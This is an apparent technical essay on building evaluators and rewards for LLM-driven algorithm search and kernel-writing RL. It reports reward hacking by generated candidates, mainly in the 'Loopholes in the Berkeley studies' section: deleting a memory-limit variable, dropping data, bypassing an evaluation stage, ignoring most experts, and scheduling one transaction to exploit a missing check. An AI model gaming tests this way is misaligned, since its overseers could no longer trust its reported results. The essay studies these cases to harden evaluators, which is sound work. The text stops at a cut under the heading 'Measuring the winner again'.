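In 2025, AlphaEvolve searched for a way to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635. Suppose the evaluator had accepted overlaps of up to 0.0001. A candidate could then add 0.00005 to every radius, which would raise the sum by 0.0013, more than the whole improvement. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the same method would add only 0.000013. The tolerance multiplied by the number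 of objects has to be small compared with the improvement.

A simple repair is to shrink every circle by the full tolerance and see whether the result still beats the record. An exact check is also possible. The numbers in a computer's memory are fractions, and two circles don't overlap if

$$(x_1-x_2)^2 + (y_1-y_2)^2 \ge (r_1+r_2)^2$$

Both sides are fractions too, so a program can compare them with whole-number arithmetic and no rounding.

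A tolerance is more dangerous when the score is a count, because a small error can add a whole unit. The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions, it is proven to be 12. In the best arrangement of 13, the closest centers are only about 4.4 percent closer together than allowed, so an evaluator with a 5 percent tolerance would accept an impossible count of 13. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593. It described the positions by points with whole-number coordinates, so the arrangement can be checked exactly.

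A count of spheres is a poor guide for a search because an arrangement that is nearly good enough scores no better than a hopeless one. The evaluator can instead fix the number of spheres and score their total overlap, which falls gradually as the arrangement improves. But a total overlap of a billionth could belong to an arrangement that small adjustments would make valid or to one that can never be made valid. The evaluator therefore still needs an exact check to establish that an arrangement found this way is valid.

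Some conditions involve infinitely many points, so a computer can test only a sample. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues met this difficulty in 2025 when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, one of which asks for the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks the sofa at a finite number of positions might miss a collision that happens between those positions. The team therefore gave credit only for the part of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the turn, and the search then rediscovered the best known shape. Tao recommends such worst-case scores, together with exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it.

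### Reaching a target or improving early

A search for numerical optimizers can score candidates by whether they reach a threshold or by their progress over the whole run. An optimizer usually gets closer to the function's lowest value with each evaluation. A *fixed-target success rate* is the share of runs that come within a set distance of that value, say $10^{-8}$, before the evaluation budget runs out. With that target, a run that ends $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ away counts as a failure and one that ends $0.9 \times 10^{-8}$ away counts as a success.

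The *area over the convergence curve* (AOCC) scores the whole run. A common version, for a budget of $B$ evaluations, is

$$\text{AOCC} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{2 - \log_{10} y_b}{10}$$

where $y_b$ is the smallest error so far after $b$ evaluations, limited to the range from $10^{-8}$ to 100. Each term is the share of all targets in that range, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, that the optimizer has reached by then. AOCC therefore replaces one target and one budget by the average over many of each, much as an uncertain deadline replaces a step by a slope. In the example, the two optimizers' final terms differ by less than 0.01.

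van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, used AOCC as the score in a search in which a language model wrote optimizers, because it reflects how quickly and consistently they make progress. They found that the better-scoring optimizers converged faster and stagnated less. Part of this follows from the score, which gives credit for early progress. The study didn't test whether AOCC leads to better optimizers than a fixed target would.

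The two measures can rank optimizers differently. Suppose one optimizer reaches an error of 0.01 almost at once and then never improves, while another stays at an error of 1 for 90 percent of the budget and then finds the lowest point. The first has an AOCC score of about 0.40 and the second about 0.28, although only the second solves the problem. AOCC suits users who may stop at any time, but here it ranks the wrong program first for users who always use the full budget and need a precise answer.

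### Limits that are real

Smoothing a limit makes sense only if a small violation does little harm, and many violations do a lot of harm. Agrawal and colleagues report that the throughput gains of earlier serving systems often failed to appear in practice because they required unacceptably high tail latency. One system built for very long prompts has published figures of a few hundred milliseconds per input token, which imply that a user would wait thousands of seconds or more for the first word.

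A smooth score can favor such a system. Suppose smooth goodput uses $\alpha = 5$ and a penalty proportional to the wait in seconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens then scores 1,000 points if it comes promptly and 700 if the user waits a minute. A server that makes everyone wait a minute but produces twice as many answers therefore scores 40 percent higher than one that answers promptly. The slower server would be useless for a chatbot but the better choice for a job that summarizes documents overnight.

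When the limit is real, a search can use the size of a violation for guidance and still refuse to accept any candidate that breaks the limit. Lysenstøen does this in a program that tunes server settings. Until it finds a configuration that meets every limit, it tries to reduce the total violation. After that, it compares configurations by goodput and treats the limits as binding. (The next section covers the size of penalties for invalid candidates and rewards for reaching milestones.)

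A hard limit also needs enough measurements to check it. Each of Lysenstøen's trials sends only five requests, but the limits apply to the slowest 1 percent. A configuration that is too slow on 3 percent of requests breaks such a limit, yet it would pass 86 percent of trials. This did no visible harm in the main experiment, where every configuration tested met the limits. In a search with configurations closer to the limits, showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of requests are too slow would take 299 consecutive requests that are all fast enough. Even a configuration that meets the limit, with only 0.5 percent of requests too slow, would fail that check nearly four times in five. To keep the risk of wrongly passing any of 100 borderline candidates at 5 percent, each would need about 760 consecutive requests that are fast enough.

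## Shaping the score: partial credit, penalties, logarithms and caps

An all-or-nothing score, like the count of spheres in the last section, gives a near miss no more credit than nonsense, so the search can't build on partial progress. Suppose a program must handle five kinds of input, and each edit has a one in ten chance of fixing each kind that is still broken and never breaks anything. If the score is the number of kinds handled, the search needs about 22 edits on average to get all five. If only a complete program scores, the search discards every partial fix, so a single edit has to make all five repairs, which takes 100,000 edits on average.

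Real searches have more guidance than this, because the language model also reads error messages. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes KernelPro, a system that writes code for graphics processors. On one task, 43 candidates in a row failed before one worked, and two refinements then took that program from 0.75 to 2.79 times the baseline's speed. During those 43 attempts, the score could only separate crashes from wrong answers, so most of the guidance must have come from the error messages.

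The amount of feedback matters too. In the Berkeley team's cloud-scheduling task, Cheng and colleagues found that cost fell by 7.7 percent when they told the model only the overall cost, 13.0 percent when they added the five worst scenarios, and 10.2 percent when they gave a full breakdown of every trace. They attribute the smaller gain from the full breakdown to overfitting.

Flat scores do more damage in reinforcement learning, where the scores (called *rewards*) also update the model. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a small Qwen model to write code for AMD's graphics processors. In one version of the training, the model writes eight programs per task and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, it learns nothing from them. With an all-or-nothing reward and a 6 percent chance of success per program, all eight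 fail in about 61 percent of groups, since $0.94^8 \approx 0.61$.

Liu and colleagues therefore give a program 0.4 points for compiling and another 1.0 if its output is correct. If 20 percent of programs compile, including the 6 percent that are also correct, the share of groups with nothing to learn from falls to about 17 percent. They rate this partial credit as highly important, but changing its value from 0.4 to 0.2 mattered much less.

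A good idea with a badly chosen constant is also a near miss. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026), a search framework applied to cosmology, tunes the numerical constants in each candidate before scoring it, so that the search compares ideas at their best settings. If the scores are noisy, this tuning adds its own winner's curse, because trying ten settings and keeping the best selects partly for luck.

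### Partial credit and gates

Cheng and colleagues recommend smooth scores that penalize an invalid program instead of scoring it zero, since a broken program may contain a useful idea. Their evidence is an experiment in which OpenEvolve tried to repair failed candidates. In one task, it turned a candidate that had timed out after 600 seconds into a program that took 2.6 seconds, the best of its run. In another, fixing a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1. These results support keeping failed programs for repair, but the experiment didn't test how many points such programs should get.

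Google Cloud seems to tell AlphaEvolve's customers to make correctness a hard gate, so that a wrong program gets a failure score however fast it is. Yet its *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, and suggests treating hard constraints as soft penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to meeting them.

Both kinds of advice can be followed at once if speed counts only after a program passes every test. Let $p$ be the share of tests passed and $g$ a performance score that is never negative. Then

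$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} p - 1 & \text{if } p < 1 \\ g & \text{if } p = 1 \end{cases}$$

Below zero, the search can climb towards correctness. No failing program can outrank a correct one, because failing programs always score less than zero.

KernelPro's score is the natural logarithm of the speedup for a correct program, −2 for wrong output and −3 for a crash. Gai and colleagues intend the gap between 0 and −2 to keep almost correct programs from outranking correct ones. But a correct program that takes more than 7.4 times as long as the baseline scores below −2, so it ranks below one that produces wrong output.

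The second formula belongs to CUDAPERF, a training system that Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) describe in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*. Its execution-based reward subtracts two points times the share of failed tests, so a program that fails one test in five gets −0.4. A correct program that takes at least 1.41 times as long as the baseline gets −0.5 or slightly less. Adding a constant to every correct program's score would close the gap in both systems. (CUDAPERF also adds a learned score for the code's structure, which can shift the comparison either way.)

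How much partial credit helps depends on how often candidates fail. In MadEvolve's four runs, 55 to 86 percent of candidates ran successfully, so a strict gate would have discarded only a minority. This is typical of searches that make small edits to working code. A model that has to write a difficult program from scratch is closer to the 6 percent case.

The tests also have to measure progress. If the right answer is "no" in four of five tests, a program that always answers "no" scores 0.8, and the search will build on it even though it does no useful work. Repairs also need a limit. KernelPro abandons a failed program after at least three repair attempts if all of them have failed.

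Google suggests scores such as −10,000, which AlphaEvolve ignores, for programs that don't run at all or break a security rule. That would be a bad choice in KernelPro, where a program's score also counts towards the average of its branch. A single crash at −10,000 would give a branch of otherwise good programs a very low average.

The Berkeley comparison offers only weak evidence on whether a correctness gate helps. OpenEvolve, which has no gate, had or shared the best average score in 10 of the 20 combinations of task and model. ShinkaEvolve, which has one, had the best in four. (These counts come from the paper's table; its text gives nine and eight.) The two frameworks differ in too many other ways to attribute OpenEvolve's lead to the missing gate.

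### Loopholes in the Berkeley studies

Partial credit assumes that a program with a higher score is closer to what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues describe four cases in which candidates scored well by skipping part of the task:

| Task | What the candidate did | Could a better formula have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing for a mixture of experts | Gave zero weight to 97 percent of the experts | Yes, but a gate is simpler |
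| Copying data between clouds | Left out some of the data, cutting the cost by 90 percent | Only partly |
| Placing models on processors | Deleted the variable that held the memory limit | No |
| Coordinating several AI agents | Bypassed a stage of the evaluation | No |

In the load-balancing case, the balance score compared the average load per processor with the highest load, so an algorithm could easily score well by ignoring most of the experts. A large enough penalty for each missing expert would have prevented this. But penalties are suited to trade-offs, and no amount of speed makes up for a model losing 97 percent of its experts. Cheng and colleagues instead required at least one copy of every expert.

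In the copying task, the score was the total cost of the transfer. Dividing that cost by the amount of data delivered would have removed most of the advantage of leaving data out, but it would still have favored a program that delivered only the parts that were cheap to send. The evaluator therefore has to check that all the data arrived.

The memory limit is a different kind of problem, because a formula can't help if the candidate controls the numbers that go into it. The program deleted the variable, caught the resulting error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. Either the evaluator has to measure memory use itself, in code the candidate can't change, or the search has to stop the model from editing that part of the file.

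Cheng and colleagues recommend the second approach. Both the deleted limit and the missing data occurred when the model could rewrite whole files. With *diff-based edits*, the model can change only marked sections, and the memory limit would have been outside them. The researchers report that full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to notice, though they don't give counts. They advise starting with diff-based edits and switching to full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code from the file that doesn't need to change.

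Restricting edits also rules out some improvements that require a new structure, so MadEvolve uses full rewrites for about 30 percent of its candidates. Such rewrites are less risky when the evaluator runs in a separate process and checks the complete output.

### What one outlier does to a speedup score

Even when every program is correct, the formula that turns speed into points can mislead a search. The simplest formula is the raw speedup ratio. If a search works on one task and keeps the highest-scoring program, replacing the ratio with its logarithm doesn't affect which program it keeps, because the candidates stay in the same order. The choice between ratio and logarithm matters when the search averages scores or adds them to other quantities.

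KernelPro does both. It arranges its programs in a tree, with each program attached to the one it was edited from, and decides where to work next by calculating for each branch

$$\text{average score} + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the branch and $N$ the number to its parent. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits, ten of them to a branch where nine programs match the baseline and the tenth has a false speedup of 100. With raw ratios, that branch averages 10.9 and its total is 11.9. A second branch, with a single program at baseline speed, has a total of 4.0, so the search keeps returning to the branch with the false speedup. With logarithms, the totals are 1.4 and 3.0, so the search tries the second branch.

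Gai and colleagues chose the logarithm because of real outliers, such as a 100-fold speedup on a task that is easy to parallelize. They argue that doubling the speed of well-optimized code may be harder than a 50-fold gain on poor code. The logarithm also removes the upward bias of averaged speedup ratios, because a speedup and an equally large slowdown cancel out. In their tests, tree search produced speedups 26 percent higher than greedy search, but this result doesn't isolate the logarithm's effect from the rest of the method.

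Three other formulas limit the largest score. AMDKernelVault adds a performance bonus to its points for compiling and correctness. For a speedup $s$ of at least 1, the bonus is

$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right)$$

CUDAPERF uses $\log_2 s$ but *clips* it, raising values below −0.5 to −0.5 and lowering values above 4 to 4. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives points for *milestones*. A wrong program gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. A correct program gets 2 instead if it is more than 5 percent faster than ordinary PyTorch code, and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's own optimizer by that margin.

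The table applies each formula to the branch with the false 100-fold speedup. The last column shows the genuine speedup that each of ten programs in another branch would need for that branch's average to be at least as high. For the milestones, both PyTorch baselines take the same time.

| Formula | Score for a speedup of 2 | Score for a speedup of 100 | Average of the branch | Honest speedup needed |
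|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 2 | 100 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Natural logarithm (KernelPro) | 0.69 | 4.61 | 0.46 | 1.58 |
| Capped squared logarithm (AMDKernelVault) | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| Clipped logarithm (CUDAPERF) | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| Milestones (CUDA Agent) | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.05 |

The cap in AMDKernelVault protects less than one might expect, barely more than a plain logarithm. Squaring makes moderate speedups worth little compared with the maximum. A speedup of 1.1 earns only 0.007 points, so the formula ignores small timing errors near the baseline, but it also ignores small improvements. (Squaring also makes a negative logarithm positive, so without the restriction to $s \ge 1$ a program at half the baseline's speed would earn as much as one at double.)

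Caps also hide real differences. AMDKernelVault's bonus reaches its maximum at a fourfold speedup. Liu and colleagues say that speedups during training were typically well below the cap, but four of the five programs in their case studies were between 4.2 and 9.1 times faster than the baseline, and all four receive the same bonus. This does little harm in training, where the aim is to make good programs more likely. But a search for the single fastest program would stop making progress at a fourfold speedup. Such a search could use the capped score for averages and the uncapped score to choose between finalists.

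A cap also doesn't remove false speedups. The program with the measured 100-fold speedup still gets the highest possible score, so it needs a second measurement, as in the timing protocol for CUDA-L1.

Normalizing the rewards afterwards can undo the protection. The standard version of AMDKernelVault's training method subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group consists of eight correct programs with rewards between 1.40 and 1.41, the division stretches those differences, which may be mostly timing noise, until they count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues saw training collapse with this division and removed it.

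### Milestones or a continuous reward

If large false speedups are the main danger, the milestones in CUDA Agent should do well, and Dai and colleagues report that they do. They trained their model once with milestones and once with the raw speedup over PyTorch's optimizer as the reward, then tested both versions on the 250 tasks in KernelBench:

| Reward | Correct programs | Faster than PyTorch's optimizer | Average speedup over it (geometric mean) |
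|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

This conflicts with the advice to make scores smooth. Part of the advantage is built in, because the milestone reward is given for beating the optimizer, which the middle column also measures. The last column is more surprising, because the model trained on milestones produced much faster programs even though the milestones give no extra credit beyond 5 percent.

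Dai and colleagues attribute this to outliers and a bias towards easy tasks. With the raw ratio, a tenfold speedup on an easy task counts as much as ten tasks where the program only matches the optimizer, so training concentrates on the easy tasks. Milestones instead give every task the same maximum score.

Coarse steps also filter noise. Suppose measured time savings are normally distributed around their true value with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A program that truly saves 10 percent of the baseline's time clears the 5 percent milestone in 99.4 percent of measurements, and one that saves nothing clears it in only 0.6 percent. The first program's reward therefore hardly ever changes, whereas a continuous reward would differ on every run. Noise can still change the reward often when the true saving is close to a milestone.

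That filter works better for training than for search. Training averages over thousands of programs, so a rare false pass has little influence. If a search tests 100 programs that save nothing, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one clears the milestone, and a search that keeps the best scorer will keep that false pass. Once a program has 3 points, the search also can't raise the score any further. The Ladder avoids this limit by measuring its steps from the best score so far.

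The experiment shows that milestones can beat the raw ratio, the formula most exposed to outliers, but it doesn't compare them with a logarithm. Dai and colleagues also report only one result for each reward. The gap of 36 percentage points on 250 tasks is far too large to come from the choice of tasks, but a single result for each reward doesn't show how much results differ between training runs.

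Mahmud and colleagues report contrary evidence. On KernelBench, CUDAPERF, which uses a clipped logarithm, produced correct programs for 93 percent of tasks and an average speedup of 6.41, compared with 86 percent and 3.09 for CUDA Agent. But the systems use different base models and training data, and CUDAPERF also rewards code structure. Without that part of the reward, its speedup was 4.3. Dai and colleagues also report different figures for CUDA Agent, with 98.8 percent correct and a speedup of 2.60 over ordinary PyTorch, so the test conditions probably differed. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks and change only the formula.

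CUDAPERF also penalizes programs with erratic running times by subtracting half the ratio of the standard deviation of those times to their mean. If the standard deviation is 10 percent of the mean, the program loses 0.05 points, about as much as it would gain by running 3.5 percent faster. This lowers the scores of the programs most likely to win by luck, although the estimate of the variation is also noisy when each program is run only a few times.

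### Weighted sums

Most users care about more than one quantity, and the usual solution is to add them up with weights. One of the Berkeley tasks, LLM-SQL, shows how easily the weights can mean something unintended. A database query runs a language model on every row of a table. If consecutive rows begin with the same text, the model can reuse earlier work, so the candidate program reorders the rows and columns to make this happen. The *hit rate* is the share of text that the model can reuse. Cheng and colleagues call the score an equally weighted average of hit rate and running time, but their formula is

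$$\text{score} = 0.95 \times \text{hit rate} + \frac{0.05}{1 + \text{running time in seconds}}$$

Cutting the running time from 3 seconds to 1 raises the second term from 0.0125 to 0.025, which adds as much to the score as 1.3 percentage points of hit rate. A cut from 30 seconds to 10 is also threefold and saves ten times as much time, but it adds only as much as 0.3 points. The formula also depends on the unit. With times in milliseconds, the cut from 3 seconds to 1 would add only 0.00003 to the score, so making the program faster would have almost no effect on the search.

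Whether 1.3 points is the right value for saving 2 seconds of reordering depends on how long the language model takes. Suppose it needs ten minutes for the whole table and each point of hit rate saves 1 percent of that, or 6 seconds. Saving 2 seconds is then worth a third of a point, so the formula overvalues it by a factor of about four. Expressing both terms in the same unit, here seconds, would remove the need to guess a weight.

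The single number also doesn't show which term produced a gain. The best framework raised the average LLM-SQL score from 0.692 for the published algorithm to 0.729. Cheng and colleagues summarize the result for this task as a comparable hit rate and a 3.9-fold speedup. But under this formula, a 3.9-fold speedup can add at most 0.016, whatever the starting time. Unless that framework's programs were much faster than that, more than half of the rise must have come from the hit rate. An evaluator that reports each term next to the total would show how much each one contributed.

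Some goals, such as load balance and running time, have no common unit. Cheng and colleagues found it hard to decide how much weight to give each, and suggest that future systems could infer the weights from a researcher's choices between solutions. Google recommends a version of this called *conjoint analysis*. An expert compares pairs of outputs, a statistical model finds the weights that best explain the choices, and the fitted formula becomes the score. The formula is least reliable for outputs unlike any the expert compared, which a search may well produce.

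Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that a search may concentrate on one term that is easy to raise and neglect the others. It recommends lowering that term's weight, which may take two or three trial runs. If the weights express what the user wants, concentrating on the easiest term is correct. If the result looks wrong, either the weights were wrong or the term's contribution should have been capped.

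Penalties can also be too small. If a scheduling policy saves 100 dollars by missing a deadline and the penalty is 50, the search will favor policies that miss deadlines. Google advises increasing the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the prompt that such solutions are invalid. The penalty has to exceed the largest gain any violation could bring. For the program that cut its transfer cost by 90 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 90 percent of the original cost.

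### Ratios, Pareto fronts and constraints

Google advises against scoring programs by a ratio, such as accuracy divided by running time, because ratios are numerically unstable. A program with 90 percent accuracy that takes 100 milliseconds scores 9 per second, while one that guesses in a microsecond with 1 percent accuracy scores 10,000. A ratio also implicitly weights accuracy against time, though it seems to avoid that choice. Its logarithm is the logarithm of accuracy minus the logarithm of time, so a 1 percent relative rise in accuracy is always worth about the same as a 1 percent cut in time.

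A *Pareto front* lets the user wait until the end of the search to choose a compromise between metrics. A program is on the front if no other program beats it on one metric while at least matching it on the rest. AlphaEvolve can keep such a front and draw parents from it. Google recommends no more than three to five metrics, because with more, nearly every program is on the front. Among 100 programs with unrelated scores, on average 5 are on the front with two metrics, 14 with three, 44 with five and 94 with ten.

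Noise makes this worse. A program needs only one lucky measurement on one metric to join the front, so each additional metric gives it another chance to join by luck. Programs at the extremes of the front, where each is best on a single metric, are the most likely to be false gains.

A constrained search optimizes one quantity while limiting another, for example by maximizing the hit rate with a running time of at most 2 seconds. This suits cases where the user knows the limit but not how much hit rate to give up for a shorter running time. However, it makes the score discontinuous at the limit again, which causes the problems described in the last section. Repeating the search with several limits shows how much the hit rate rises with each extra second, but it multiplies the computing time.

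When one goal comes first, a search can use a second goal only to break ties. KernelPro has an option that puts speed first and energy use second, and in a preliminary test it cut energy use by 11.6 percent at the same speed. If the scores are noisy, the search must also define a tie, for example by treating times within 2 percent of each other as equal. Measured times are almost never exactly equal, so without such a margin the second goal will almost never count.

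### An average that hid a loss

A plain average is a weighted sum with equal weights, which can be the wrong weights. In MadEvolve's first application, candidates reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from its distribution today. Cosmologists use such reconstructions to measure a faint pattern that sound waves left in the distribution of matter. For each length scale, from very large structures to small ones, the evaluator calculates the correlation between the reconstruction and the true starting conditions of a simulation. At first, the score was the average of these correlations.

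The search raised this average by giving up much accuracy at large scales for marginal gains at small ones. With 50 scales, for example, a program could lose 0.10 in correlation at each of ten large scales, gain 0.03 at each of the other forty and raise the average by 0.004. But the sound-wave pattern is mainly in the large scales, so Li and colleagues call the resulting programs scientifically useless despite their high scores.

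Repeated measurements or a larger test set would not have helped, because the gain in the average was real. Li and colleagues noticed the problem because they knew which scales mattered. They added a penalty for programs whose correlation at large scales fell below a minimum. A simple penalty of this kind would be

$$\text{score} = \text{average correlation} - \lambda \max(0,\ c - r_{\text{large}})$$

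where $r_{\text{large}}$ is the lowest correlation at any large scale, $c$ is the required minimum and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. A program above the minimum loses nothing, and one slightly below it loses a little, so the search still has a slope to climb back.

Li and colleagues report that the penalty ended the problem. The search then improved the average correlation from 0.752 to 0.924 when it started from the standard method, and from 0.933 to 0.959 when it started from the best method they knew. It scored its candidates on one simulation, but tests on other simulations showed no sign of overfitting.

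In the example with 50 scales, the program gained 0.004 by losing 0.10 at large scales. If it had started at the minimum, any $\lambda$ above 0.04 would have made that change lower its score. A program that starts well above the minimum, $c$, can still raise its score by giving up large-scale accuracy until it reaches $c$. The minimum therefore has to come from what the measurement requires, not from what current programs achieve.

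## Checking the metric and confirming the gain

The cosmologists did not learn that their average favored the wrong scales until a search had exploited it. A team can find many such faults earlier by testing the evaluator on programs whose quality is already known. After the search, the team can take new measurements to see how much of the reported gain is real.

### Scoring copies of one program

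Submitting the incumbent 20 times, as if each copy were a new candidate, measures the noise. The copies are equally good, so any spread in their scores is noise. Twenty scores give the standard deviation of the noise to within about 16 percent, which is accurate enough to estimate the winner's curse for a planned number of candidates.

A more thorough version runs the whole search but replaces the language model with a script that returns the incumbent after a harmless edit, such as reordering two functions. Any gain in this search is false. The result includes the effects of rare large errors, drift in the machine's speed, stale cached results and chance differences in memory layout, which the formula for normally distributed noise leaves out. This version takes as many evaluations as a real search.

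Neither version shows whether a program scored well only because the fixed set of test cases happened to suit it. To check that, the evaluator has to score the program on several separately drawn sets of test cases.

### A control that never changed

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used this kind of control to study language models that train on their own answers. They ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluations as the trained models. With one answer per problem, the untrained copy appeared to learn 6 of 200 math problems and forget 9 between two evaluations. Most such changes arose because the server processed many requests together, and sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

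Sampling more answers per problem did not always prevent false gains. Under one published rule, a problem counts as newly solvable if the model fails all 128 attempts before training and succeeds at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. This rule counted the untrained copy as newly able to solve 7 of the 25 problems it had failed before. This can happen by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

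Requiring two successes removed all seven false discoveries. But each training method in the study had started with its own evaluation of the untrained model, so Xu and colleagues had 11 of these, which form 110 before-and-after pairs. Across the pairs, the stricter rule still counted 5.8 percent of the unsolved problems as newly solvable, and 13.6 percent in the worst pair. (The pairs overlap, so they contain much less information than 110 independent tests.)

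Under the original rule, one form of self-training made 17 to 36 percent of the unsolved problems newly solvable in three runs, which is within the untrained copy's range of 0 to 36 percent (18 percent on average). Training on a stronger model's answers reached 55 to 67 percent, which is clearly a real effect. Xu and colleagues then replaced the rule with a statistical test that compares each problem with all 1,408 baseline attempts. The test found no improvements in held-out evaluations of the untrained model.

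Algorithm searches also need a control for each statistic they report. For example, if a new program is exactly as fast as the old one, noisy timings will still show it ahead on about 25 of 50 workloads.

### Programs with a known order

A team should also score a few programs whose correct ranking it already knows, such as the original, a good published version and a copy of the original deliberately slowed by 1 percent. If single timings have 2 percent noise, the evaluator will rank the slowed copy behind the original only about 64 times in 100. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation's *resolution* as the smallest true improvement it can reliably detect. A search can't build on improvements smaller than this.

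The test programs should include some that cheat, for instance by returning a constant or doing a tenth of the work. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this would have helped. The task was the Berkeley team's transaction-scheduling problem, in which a program arranges 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checked the schedule for duplicates but not for missing transactions. One program scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

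That program came from the search strategy AdaEvolve, which found the trick in 2 of 40 searches. The best program from OpenEvolve left out about 45 transactions in one workload and scored 4,973. Only the program from the third strategy, EvoX, scheduled every transaction, and it had the lowest score, 4,386. A hand-written program that scheduled one transaction would have exposed the fault in one evaluation.

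### Agreement between the proxy and the full measurement

A proxy used in the search has to rank candidates in roughly the same order as the full measurement. A common measure of agreement is *Kendall's τ*, the share of candidate pairs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

A proxy can have a good overall τ even if it can't rank working programs. Suppose half of 100 programs are broken, and the proxy separates broken programs from working ones but orders each group at random. It ranks about 75 percent of all pairs correctly, so τ is about 0.5. Among the working programs, the only ones that matter late in a search, τ is about zero.

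A proxy's scores correlate less with true quality among the top-scoring programs, even when the proxy is equally accurate everywhere, because those programs differ less from one another. If proxy scores and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8 across all programs, the correlation within the proxy's top tenth is only 0.48. A team should therefore calculate the correlation separately for the leading candidates. It should also run the full measurement on some programs that the proxy ranked low, to find good ones that the proxy missed.

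*Signal and Noise* (2025) tests a related idea on 30 benchmarks for language models, using 375 models with between 60 million and 32 billion parameters. Developers often compare training methods on small models to decide how to train a large one. *Signal* is how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and *noise* is random variation in the scores. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to more reliable decisions. Dropping the noisiest subtasks improved reliability, as did averaging a model's results at several points in training.

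For a search, the same ratio compares the spread of true quality, $s$, with the noise, $e$. One way to estimate it is to score 100 working candidates twice, with new noise each time. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, the share of the winner's lead that is real. If the true share is 0.2, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1.

Zeng and colleagues wrote 100 *skills*, short texts of advice for an AI agent, and tested them on 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. A skill's score from one attempt per task barely predicted its quality on the remaining attempts. The rank correlation was 0.054, and the higher-scoring of two skills was the better one 49.7 percent of the time. Language models that read the full record of each attempt were no better at predicting quality.

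They attribute this to noise, but the skills may also have differed very little. In a separate pool of 100 skills, picking the best one for each task appeared to raise the success rate from 49.2 to 61.8 percent. A simulation in which all the skills were equally good produced most of this rise, and the real results exceeded it by only 3.3 to 3.4 points. Better skills did exist, but finding them would require a very precise evaluator.

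### Cascades from cheap to expensive tests

Many searches test their candidates in a *cascade*. Every program gets a quick test, the best go on to a longer one, and only a few reach the full measurement. This saves a lot of computing time, but each stage can discard good programs and keep lucky ones.

Suppose a quick test passes the top 100 of 1,000 candidates. The chance that the truly best candidate is among them rises with the correlation between test score and true quality, from about 37 percent at a correlation of 0.3 to 65 percent at 0.5 and 99 percent at 0.8. Each additional stage adds to the risk of losing the best candidate. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of three stages, it passes all three 73 percent of the time.

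The survivors' scores are too high as well. If the correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, the top tenth of candidates score on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but their true quality averages only 0.88 standard deviations above it. The next stage should therefore use new test cases and seeds, and the earlier scores should be discarded.

A cascade's quick test can discard good programs without anyone noticing. To check for this, the search can run the full measurement on a random sample of the rejected programs. Suppose the quick test rejected 900 programs and the search samples 20 of them. If 2 of the 20 beat the typical survivor, the quick test probably discarded dozens of good programs.

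*Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, by Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, describes another problem. When an agent chooses its own quick test for each candidate, one candidate may train for longer or on easier data than another, so their scores aren't comparable. The researchers move the test outside the agent and apply it to every candidate.

The search for Lion, an optimizer for training neural networks, was an early large-scale use of a cascade. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how researchers at Google found it by searching through programs. Large training tasks took too much compute to use for every candidate, so the researchers first scored programs on small ones, but many that did well there did not work on large tasks. Promising programs therefore moved on to tasks about 10 times as large, and those that beat the standard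 optimizer moved on to tasks about 100 times as large. The researchers also simplified the programs by removing statements that had little effect.

The result was a short rule that uses only the sign of each weight's update and needs less memory than the usual optimizer. It worked across several kinds of networks. But a cascade can only test models up to the size its designers have the compute to run. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, still advises checking discovered optimizers like Lion across model sizes and training conditions.

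### Measuring the winner again

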